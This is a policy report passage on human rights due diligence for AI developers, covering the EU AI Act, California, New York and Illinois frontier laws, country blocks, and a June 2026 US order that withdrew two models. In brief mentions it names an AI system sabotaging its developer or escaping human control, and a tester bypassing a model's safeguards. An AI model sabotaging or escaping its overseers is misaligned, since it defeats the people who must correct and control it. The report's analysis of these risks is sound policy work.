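*Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) explains how the European Union's AI Act separates dangerous uses from dangerous models. The act classes an AI system as high-risk mainly because of its intended use, such as screening job applicants, and its predictable misuse. It classes a general-purpose model as a "systemic risk" because of what the model can do, whatever its developer intends. It presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic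 operations.

Due diligence can cover both, because neither severity nor foreseeability depends on place. The OECD asks developers to consider any misuse they can reasonably foresee, and suggests setting thresholds of severity and likelihood that trigger deeper due diligence. A developer could therefore treat a test result as a trigger, as it would a coup. If tests showed that a new model gives a novice real help with a nerve agent, the heightened process would start even if the developer sold only in a stable country such as Denmark.

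This brings the danger into the process, but most of the later steps then barely apply. A possible pandemic has no opposing sides to map. Everyone is at risk, so the developer cannot properly consult the people affected, and no fund could compensate them. Most of the protection would come from the test and the safeguards that follow it, and frontier safety frameworks already provide both.

Due diligence would still add a responsibility to the victims, which those frameworks lack. Kierans and colleagues think AI companies should stay responsible when others misuse their systems. They cite nuclear power, where operators remain liable for harm by third parties if the operators' security was inadequate. Place also affects how severe a cyberattack is. A hospital in Oslo can send patients elsewhere while it restores its computers, but a hospital in a besieged town may have nowhere to send them.

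### Users the developer will never meet

The OECD accepts that the maker of a general-purpose system might be linked to harm through hundreds or thousands of business relationships, not counting individuals who use the system through an app. It expects the developer to work out where the danger is greatest and start there, rather than examine every relationship. The developer should also be able to show outsiders a credible order of priority, with targets and deadlines.

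Some of the riskiest groups of customers are easy to identify. On a recent call for members of the Global Network Initiative, Marlena Wisniak of the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law argued that companies should assess AI by use and sector. She singled out policing and immigration enforcement, where the people facing the most autonomous systems usually have the least power to object (Yang, 2026, *Evolving Human Rights Due Diligence and Impact Assessments*). A developer serves far fewer police forces and border agencies than individual users, and it can examine these agencies before signing a contract.

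Developers can also learn more about ordinary users than this objection assumes. According to ChinaTalk, a newsletter on China and technology, Anthropic checks phone numbers, credit cards and billing addresses at registration. Since September 2025 it has refused service to any organisation majority-owned by companies from unsupported regions such as China, wherever that organisation operates. In April 2026 it began asking selected users for a photo ID and a live selfie.

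But knowing who someone is tells a developer little about what they plan to do. An officer in military intelligence can open an account as a private citizen with a genuine passport. Resale makes even a customer's identity unreliable. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) describes a commercial market in unofficial services that sell discounted access to frontier models without regional limits. The customer in the developer's records may be a reseller with many customers of its own.

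The OECD's approach therefore works fairly well for institutions and poorly for individuals. With individuals, the developer has to rely mainly on the product itself, including what the model refuses and how much one account can do. A safer design can protect people even if the developer never learns the user's name. The OECD's approach allows for this, since it traces many harms that occur after a sale to unaddressed risks in a product's design.

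### Releases that outpace consultation

Anthropic released three versions of Claude Fable between June and early December 2026, according to the dates in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026). The Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro and Amazon's Ergo came out within four weeks of each other. By contrast, the two companies that the UN Working Group praised in Colombia spent two years on community development before they began technical work.

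Participants in GNI's latest round of company assessments raised the same problem. They asked how to carry out due diligence effectively on AI products that spread so quickly, and when a human rights impact assessment makes sense instead.

A developer can avoid much of the delay by separating what changes at each release from what stays the same. A new model version does not change the history of a conflict, the armed groups involved or which customers are dangerous. If the developer keeps its knowledge of these current and pays a standing group of local experts, a modest upgrade needs only new tests and a few quick conversations. The tests that Raman and colleagues propose suit this approach because they examine a model's outputs, which evaluators can collect again for each version.

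A new ability takes longer. When a model can match voices to speakers for the first time, the developer has new questions for people it may never have spoken to. It should hold back that feature until it has consulted those people, but it can release the rest of the model.

Companies also want faster assessments. Sustainable Brands reports that Alex Walden, Google's global head of human rights, told a conference about the company's efforts to ensure "speed and scale" in its assessments. AI could help by sorting what people tell the company, but BIICL, a British institute for international law, warns against treating AI-generated summaries as a complete account of affected people's views. A company might leave out a vulnerable group because the group's answers look statistically insignificant, even though in a conflict that group may be the one facing expulsion.

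### Agents that change after the assessment

An AI agent acts on a user's behalf, draws on data from several services and may delegate tasks to other agents. Suppose a police force buys one to answer officers' questions about procedure, and the developer assesses the risks and approves the sale. Over the next year the force connects the agent to number-plate cameras, arrest records and a face-matching service, and the agent stores what it finds. The agent can now suggest whom to stop, although the underlying model hasn't changed since the developer assessed it.

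Wisniak is especially worried about systems that combine predictive targeting, biometric matching and case management with little human involvement. Yang cites research in which language models inferred the location, income and sex of real Reddit users with up to 85 per cent accuracy, even from anonymised profiles. Memory adds to the danger because an agent could assemble such guesses into a file on one person over several months. That person may never have used the agent or agreed to anything, and would have trouble discovering the file, let alone challenging it.

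ECNL concludes that due diligence must continue throughout an agent's life. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026) similarly recommends updating an assessment after a material change in the model, the provider or the context. Ordinary due diligence already requires such ongoing reassessment.

Learning that an agent has changed is harder, because the customer usually decides what to connect to it. A developer that hosts the agent can require permission for new connections to sensitive data and suspend customers who don't ask. If the agent runs on the customer's own servers, the developer has little to rely on except the contract. Agents that customers can alter without the developer knowing are therefore a bigger problem for due diligence than frequent model releases.

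### When a rival will supply the model

A developer may achieve little by refusing a customer who can get an equivalent model elsewhere. Raschka estimates how long the customer would have to wait for an open-weight one. He takes each open-weight model's score on an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis and finds the first day a publicly available closed model had reached that score. On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind by this measure, and the best American one, Ergo, was 177 days behind. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) puts the gap at about 4.4 months, based on the length of task a model can complete. Mozilla campaigns for open models, but its figure is close to Raschka's.

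An army refused access to the best closed model could therefore expect to download something comparable within a few months.

The News International's *OpenAI, Google sold AI access to blacklisted China firms* (2026), citing a Financial Times investigation, reports that the two companies supplied AI to Singapore subsidiaries of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent, Chinese companies that the Pentagon accuses of ties to China's military. The sales were legal because US export controls target particular entities and locations. Anthropic's ownership rule excludes majority-owned subsidiaries like these, but they could evidently still buy advanced AI from OpenAI and Google.

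Refusal still ends the developer's part in the harm, and it can give people time to protect themselves. A three-month delay may be enough for software companies to fix weaknesses that a new model can find, or for activists to change phones and leave a city, but it is far too short to prepare for a new disease. A customer that turns to open weights also needs its own hardware and engineers, which a defence ministry can arrange more easily than a militia.

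An average score can also hide a larger gap in the ability that matters. A rival's model might be three months behind on average but much further behind at transcribing a minority language such as Velari. Refusal is most useful when the developer has a real lead in the dangerous ability and other suppliers also refuse. It is least useful for common abilities, such as translation between major languages, and may do harm if the customer moves to a supplier that does no monitoring. Persuading other American developers to refuse their own government will be especially hard after what happened to Anthropic.

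### What a block costs

Like the mineral boycott in eastern Congo, blocking a whole country from using a model takes much less effort than finding the dangerous customers there, but it also cuts off doctors, journalists and families.

In October 2026, ChatGPT app users in Iran began to see a message that their country was not supported. According to Gooya News' *اختلال دسترسی ایرانی‌ها به چت‌جی‌پی‌تی* (2026), sanctions had kept Iranians out of ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and Claude since each was launched, but Iran's communications ministry had found technical ways around the ChatGPT block. These workarounds had apparently stopped working. A deputy minister, Behzad Akbari, says the United States bars Iranians from about 30 per cent of the main internet sites and services, including cloud services and tools for teaching and programming. He has an interest in blaming sanctions, so the figure may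 be too high.

While the workaround lasted, ordinary Iranians relied on their government for access to the app. If a developer blocks a country because of its government's abuses, the government may therefore be better at evading the block than the people it abuses.

Bao, Sun and Teplitskiy (2024), in *Where there's a will there's a way*, measured scientists' evasion of OpenAI's country bans on ChatGPT. They trained a program to recognise wording that early versions of ChatGPT overused, such as "delve", and applied it to preprints, which are papers posted online before journal publication. It found signs of ChatGPT in about 12.6 per cent of preprints by August 2023. Use was 7.7 per cent higher in countries with a ban than in those without one.

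More than 80 per cent of the preprints from countries without access came from China, so the result mainly describes Chinese scientists. It also predates the tighter blocks that OpenAI introduced in July 2024. When Italy banned ChatGPT for four weeks in 2023, internet users there also quickly turned to tools that hide their location. A nurse in a besieged town may have no foreign bank card, no spare money and no reliable connection, so these studies probably understate how well a block would keep her from using the model.

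Evasion also carries risks. *Real Money, Fake Models* warns of unofficial services that misstate which model they supply. A doctor who used one could unknowingly get answers from a weaker model, and the service's operator could read the patient's details.

Stricter identity checks stop more evasion but can exclude people who have left the country. In Meduza's *Claude users say their accounts were banned after verification* (2026), people living in New Zealand, Georgia and Armenia describe losing their accounts after showing Russian documents. The cause is unclear, because Anthropic had not commented, its published policy lists supported places without mentioning nationality, and some Chinese citizens passed the same kind of check. But a rule based on passports would protect human rights poorly, because refugees usually hold passports from the government they fled. A restriction can also affect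 people it was not aimed at. *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic's top models* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that when the US government told Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two models, the company disabled them worldwide.

These reports show who lost access, but not how many patients or refugees were harmed as a result. A developer considering blocking access has to estimate that harm with little evidence.

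Heightened due diligence requires a developer to consider how blocking access would harm people who depend on its service, because the standard for responsible exit covers them. It favours measures narrower than a block, such as those in the Sarenia plan. This works well when the developer is free to choose. When sanctions law requires the block, the developer can do little except ask the government for an exemption. Open models are more useful to people cut off in this way. Mozilla describes farmers in East Africa who photograph a cassava leaf and get a diagnosis from a model on the phone, with no signal.

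### Which harms need a different tool?

Due diligence works best when the developer can identify who might do the harm, can talk to people who know the setting, and still has some control over the product. For several of the main dangers of AI, only some of these conditions hold, or none do.

| Harm | What heightened due diligence adds | What must do most of the work |
|---|---|---|
| A government uses a model to find and arrest critics | Identifies the customer before the sale and sets limits | Heightened due diligence, backed by technical controls |
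| Many people use a chatbot to stir up hatred | Warns where and when violence is likely | Filters, and reviewers who speak the local languages |
| An agent builds files on people who never used it | Identifies the sectors where this is most dangerous | Limits on memory and data access, with repeated checks |
| Someone in a peaceful country makes a biological weapon | Adds a responsibility to victims | Capability tests and safeguards that apply everywhere |
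| An AI system sabotages its own developer | Very little | Capability tests and limits on the system's access |

A developer should therefore run capability tests and a conflict analysis before each major release, and let either one stop it.

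## Which laws could make heightened due diligence binding on AI developers?

No existing law requires an AI developer to analyse a conflict before it releases a model. The European Union and three US states regulate frontier models, but mainly to prevent catastrophes such as a biological attack. In June 2026 the US government forced a developer to withdraw two models within hours, but it did so to protect national security, not human rights.

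### Five tests of an enforceable duty

The failures in mining, cement and telecoms suggest five things a binding law would need.

- **A trigger that someone else can declare.** Under the UN guidance the company itself decides whether an area is conflict-affected.
- **A record made before the decision.** A regulator can then see what the company knew while it still had a choice. Telenor gave Norway's contact point no human rights assessment of the sale of its Myanmar business.
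- **An outside check.** Hardly any companies had their conflict minerals reports audited.
- **A sanction that costs more than complying.** Lafarge's French fines came to barely more than it had paid the armed groups.
- **A route for those harmed.** The Paris court convicted Lafarge, but its former Syrian employees got no compensation.

### The EU AI Act

The AI Act's strictest rules for general-purpose models apply to those with "systemic risk", which the act presumes when training takes more than 10^25 operations. The European Commission can also designate a model below that threshold, as Kierans and colleagues explain. Its criteria include the model's autonomy and its market impact, which the act presumes once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access. The Commission can therefore subject a developer to these rules, but a coup in a country where people use the model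 does not trigger them.

The developer of such a model must test it, assess and reduce its systemic risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents. The act's definition of systemic risk includes foreseeable harm to fundamental rights, which seems to allow for a conflict analysis. But the duty covers only risks "at Union level". The torture of strike organisers in Sarenia would not count, and even the pursuit of exiles living in Europe might be too small.

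A voluntary code of practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, sets out one way to comply. Signatories must assess four dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of human control; and harmful manipulation. They must also look for other systemic risks, including risks to fundamental rights, but each developer judges whether it has found one. The developer reports its assessment to the Commission's AI Office, so officials can read a record made around the time of release.

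The act doesn't apply to AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. It therefore doesn't cover a targeting system that an army builds on a general-purpose model, though it still covers the model itself if the developer also sells it to the public. The developer must then test the model for general dangers, but the act doesn't require anyone to examine the targeting system.

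The duties for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025. The act set 2 August 2026 as the date from which the Commission could fine their developers up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The act gives victims no right to compensation, and Kierans and colleagues note that the EU abandoned a separate AI Liability Directive in early 2025.

### California, New York and Illinois

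California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on frontier models. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that the laws are similar enough to form a national standard in practice. Their main duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The California and New York laws cover models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold.

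The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, requires large developers to publish a frontier AI framework, follow it and review it every year. By the time a developer releases a model, it must publish the model's languages, intended uses and restrictions, and a summary of its catastrophic risk assessment. The developer does not have to name the countries or customers that will get the model.

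SB 53 sets much the same threshold for catastrophic risk as OpenAI's newer framework: more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve a model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping human control. Sarenia's army could use a model to find and torture 1,500 people without meeting this definition, because officers, not the model, would make the arrests.

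SB 53's most useful provision makes a developer's own framework binding. California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation from a large developer that doesn't follow its framework. In principle, a developer that wrote a conflict analysis into its framework would have to carry it out. But the law requires the framework to cover only catastrophic risks, and the penalties give developers a reason to leave out voluntary commitments, so a cautious lawyer would advise putting the conflict analysis in another document.

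The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* bars large developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state unless they have filed a disclosure statement about their ownership and contacts. The penalty for not filing is only $1,000 a day. The office that runs the scheme may consider further reporting requirements that serve safety and transparency. These could conceivably cover sales in conflict zones, although developers would argue that such a rule went beyond the law's purpose.

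| State | In force | Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | January 2026 | 15 days | $1 million per violation |
| New York | 1 January 2027 | 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| Illinois | 1 January 2027; audits from 2028 | 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

All three laws shorten the deadline to 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The fines are small for companies of this size. A developer with $10 billion in revenue could owe $300 million under the EU act, but $1 million for a first violation in New York. (Latham & Watkins (2026) and the software distributor Carahsoft set out the Illinois penalties and deadlines.)

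Illinois's SB 315 is the first state law to require independent audits of frontier AI developers. Annual audits start on 1 January 2028, or 90 days after a company first qualifies if that is later, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. A California Assembly committee analysis shows that the state's legislators considered requiring audits from 2030 but removed the requirement from SB 53. In Illinois, the auditor checks compliance with the law's framework requirements, and LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) lists rules on access and on publishing the results. The audit is a real outside check, but it will not reveal anything about conflict if the developer's framework never mentions it.

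None of the three laws lets people harmed by a model sue under its transparency and safety rules. But California and New York leave other legal claims intact, so a victim could still sue for negligence. Kierans and colleagues argue that voluntary AI standards can carry legal weight, citing a 1932 American case about a tugboat with no working radio receiver. The court found a breach of the duty of care even though tugs commonly sailed without one, because a radio cost little compared with the cargo lost. On that reasoning, a judge might treat the OECD's guidance on AI as evidence of what reasonable care requires, even if most developers ignored it. Someone in Sarenia would first have to persuade an American court to hear a claim about harm abroad.

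Congress could override the state laws. A presidential order of December 2025 called for federal legislation to do so (Morrison Foerster, 2025), and Illinois passed its law despite strong opposition from the Trump administration (Skadden, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). A Republican and a Democrat in the House have since proposed a federal law, the FRONTIER Act, with independent audits and transparency reports (Washington Examiner, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*). The bill also defines a frontier model by the 10^26 threshold (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, *Section-by-Section Summary*, 2026). Like that of the state laws, its coverage therefore depends on the model's size rather than on who will use it or where.

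### The June 2026 shutdown

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed the executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026). It requires agencies to develop a classified test of models' hacking ability, which the director of the National Security Agency uses to decide which models are "covered frontier models". Developers may voluntarily give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The order does not authorise mandatory licensing or create rights that anyone could enforce in court.

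On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to end access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so within hours it withdrew both models for everyone. The law firm HSF Kramer (2026) points out that Anthropic had already given the government a preview and worked with it to reduce the risks.

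*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports the two sides' conflicting accounts. The former White House adviser David Sacks said a trusted partner, reportedly Amazon, had bypassed Fable's safeguards in a way that could make a cyber weapon work, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. Anthropic said the tester had found a narrow flaw that exposed a few minor vulnerabilities, which other public models could also find.

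The legal basis was uncertain too. Rozenshtein thinks the department probably used an "is informed" letter, which lets it require an export licence from one company without public consultation. But a hosted model's weights stay on the developer's servers, and export controls have not traditionally covered foreigners' remote use of American software. In January the House had passed a bill to extend the controls to remote access, which suggests that many legislators thought existing law did not cover such access.

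Sobhan (2026) reported in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that the government lifted the restrictions on 30 June. Anthropic had restored worldwide access to Fable 5 by 1 July, according to Bove (2026) in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*.

Other developers took notice. On 26 June OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, and it had to wait until July for approval of a broad release. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) calls the framework "voluntary" in name only. The think tank is a critic of the administration, but the sequence of events supports its description. The administration reportedly finished the framework in early August without publishing it. Protect Democracy, an advocacy group, is suing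 for information about it, as described by Allen (2026), in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*. The framework was still unpublished on 13 October, when Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, noted that outsiders did not know which models it covers. (Adam Conner also wrote the think tank's article, so the two are not independent assessments.)

The shutdown shows that a government can act as quickly as a developer can release a model. The trigger was outside the company's control, and the sanction was severe. But there was no public record of the reasons, no independent check of the disputed facts and no provision for users who lost access. A clinic or newsroom that relied on Fable 5 had a few hours' notice at most, which would fail any standard of responsible exit.

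### Which AI developers would the EU directive reach?

Freshfields' *OECD Publishes Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI* (2026) lists the EU's due diligence directive among the binding laws that apply to some AI risks. The directive's threshold for non-EU companies is €1.5 billion in turnover inside the EU, and Alphabet (Google's parent), Microsoft, Amazon and Meta are all well above it.

OpenAI and Anthropic are less certain to be covered, because the test depends on their EU sales. A developer that earned a fifth of its revenue in the EU would qualify once its worldwide revenue passed €7.5 billion for two years in a row. Both companies could well qualify by July 2029, when the directive first applies. Mistral, a French developer, would not be covered until it had more than 5,000 employees and enough turnover.

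The directive largely excludes customers' use of a product, so a developer would have clearer duties to the people who label its training data than to people an army locates using the developer's model.

Hosted access might narrow that gap. When military intelligence sends a recording to a hosted model, the developer's computers identify the speaker. A claimant could argue that this is part of the developer's operations, which the directive does cover, unlike a buyer's use of a bulldozer. The developer would answer that the customer chose the recording and the purpose. The claimant's argument is plausible but untested. Even if it succeeded, a developer that published its weights might escape the duty because it would run nothing for the army. That would be an odd result, since the developer would have given up all control.

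| Law | Trigger | Record before release | Outside check | Sanction | Route for those harmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Training size or Commission decision | Yes, on systemic risks | AI Office | 3 per cent of turnover or €15 million | None of its own |
| State laws | Training size; main duties also depend on revenue | Yes, on catastrophic risks | Audits in Illinois from 2028 | $1 million to $3 million per violation | None of their own |
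| US export controls | Government decision | None public | None | Immediate loss of users | None |
| EU due diligence directive | Company size | Yes, but not tied to a release | National regulators | Fines of up to 3 per cent of turnover | Complaint to a regulator; damages under national law |

None of these laws has a trigger based on conflict. To add one, a legislature could let a public body, such as a human rights commission, publish a list of conflict-affected areas and give developers a deadline to respond.

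### Liability with a due diligence defence

A law could make a developer liable when a customer uses its model for grave abuse in a listed area, unless the developer can show that it carried out heightened due diligence. Britain's Bribery Act 2010 similarly makes it an offence for a company if someone acting for it pays a bribe to win business for it, unless the company had adequate procedures to prevent bribery.

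The developer, which holds the records, would then bear the burden of proof. This would also change the incentive that the Lundin trial created, where risk assessments mainly helped the prosecution. A developer would have a defence only if it had investigated and acted on what it found.

However, a victim could sue only after the harm, and the case might take many years. The victim would still have to show that the army used this model and not a rival's, which may be impossible without the developer's logs. Companies would press for a checklist that guarantees the defence, which would bring back the problem of paperwork. In the United States, Congress would probably have to create the claim, since the Supreme Court's Cisco ruling stops judges from creating one under international law.

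### A licence condition

Licensing can prevent harm rather than punish it afterwards. For example, a regulator could forbid a developer to sell voice matching to a police force in a listed country until the developer had submitted a conflict analysis. Licensing suits open-weight releases especially well because, as Khawam (2026) stresses in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, a developer loses control of the weights once it publishes them.

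Export law already has some precedents. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* notes that the US Commerce Department has extended its export controls to surveillance vendors. Under the EU's Regulation 2021/821, an exporter must notify the authorities if its due diligence shows that a customer intends to use surveillance technology for internal repression or serious violations of human rights or humanitarian law. The authorities then decide whether to require a licence. The rule covers technology specially designed for covert surveillance, so it probably wouldn't apply to a general-purpose model.

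The main objection is that this gives officials power they could abuse. The Center for American Progress imagines an administration that lets only one political party use a new model before an election, or blocks a competitor of a company the president's family has invested in. Days before the June shutdown, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that government should be able to block a dangerous model after an outside assessment, with protection against political favouritism. Requiring officials to publish their reasons and allowing a quick appeal to a court would provide some of that protection.

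Licensing requirements would not remove the conflict of interest when an allied army wants the model, since the licensing official's government may want that army to win. A US licensing scheme would also need authority from an existing statute or a new act of Congress, according to Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* (2026). Requiring a license for every model version would be slow, so it would make more sense to require one only for dangerous combinations of capability and customer.

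### A procurement condition

Governments could refuse to buy AI from any developer that has not carried out heightened due diligence. This could take effect sooner than a new liability law, because a buyer can write the condition into its next contract. The buyer can then demand the due diligence records and end the contract after a breach. Health services, aid agencies and development banks would be good buyers to start with, because they have little reason to want the condition weakened.

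The Pentagon used the same power in the opposite direction in its dispute with Anthropic. Contracts can also weaken legislation, since SB 53 does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a developer and a federal body. A procurement condition would not bind a developer that sells only to private customers or gives its weights away.

### Complaints to National Contact Points

Campaigners can already complain about AI developers to National Contact Points under the OECD Guidelines, which cover both customers' use of a product and armed conflict. They don't need to prove a crime or show that a model crossed a threshold of computing power.

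But the offices have no binding powers, and a developer would have replaced its model many times in the time the Telenor case took. Governments could give the findings more force by denying public contracts or export support to companies that refuse to take part, as Canada did with a mining company. This would encourage cooperation, but it would have little effect on developers that don't need public contracts or export support.

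### When the customer is the state's own army

Each of these designs could fail if governments exempt their own armed forces, as they already tend to do. California and New York exclude risks from "lawful activity of the federal government", and the EU excludes military systems. A new law could therefore leave out the people most exposed to AI in a war.

Governments have a case for some exemption, because an army can't publish whom it is watching or let a supplier's critics read its plans, and humanitarian law already binds its soldiers. But due diligence is a duty on the supplier, which can write a conflict analysis without publishing it. A security-cleared inspector or a parliamentary committee could review the analysis in secret and report only whether it was adequate. The reviewer would need protection from dismissal, because the government would still be supervising its own purchases.

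The case for exempting foreign armies is much weaker. A legislature unwilling to restrict its own country's forces could still require developers to conduct due diligence before supplying another country's. Such a law would cover sales to Sarenia's army but not Anthropic's contract with the Pentagon.
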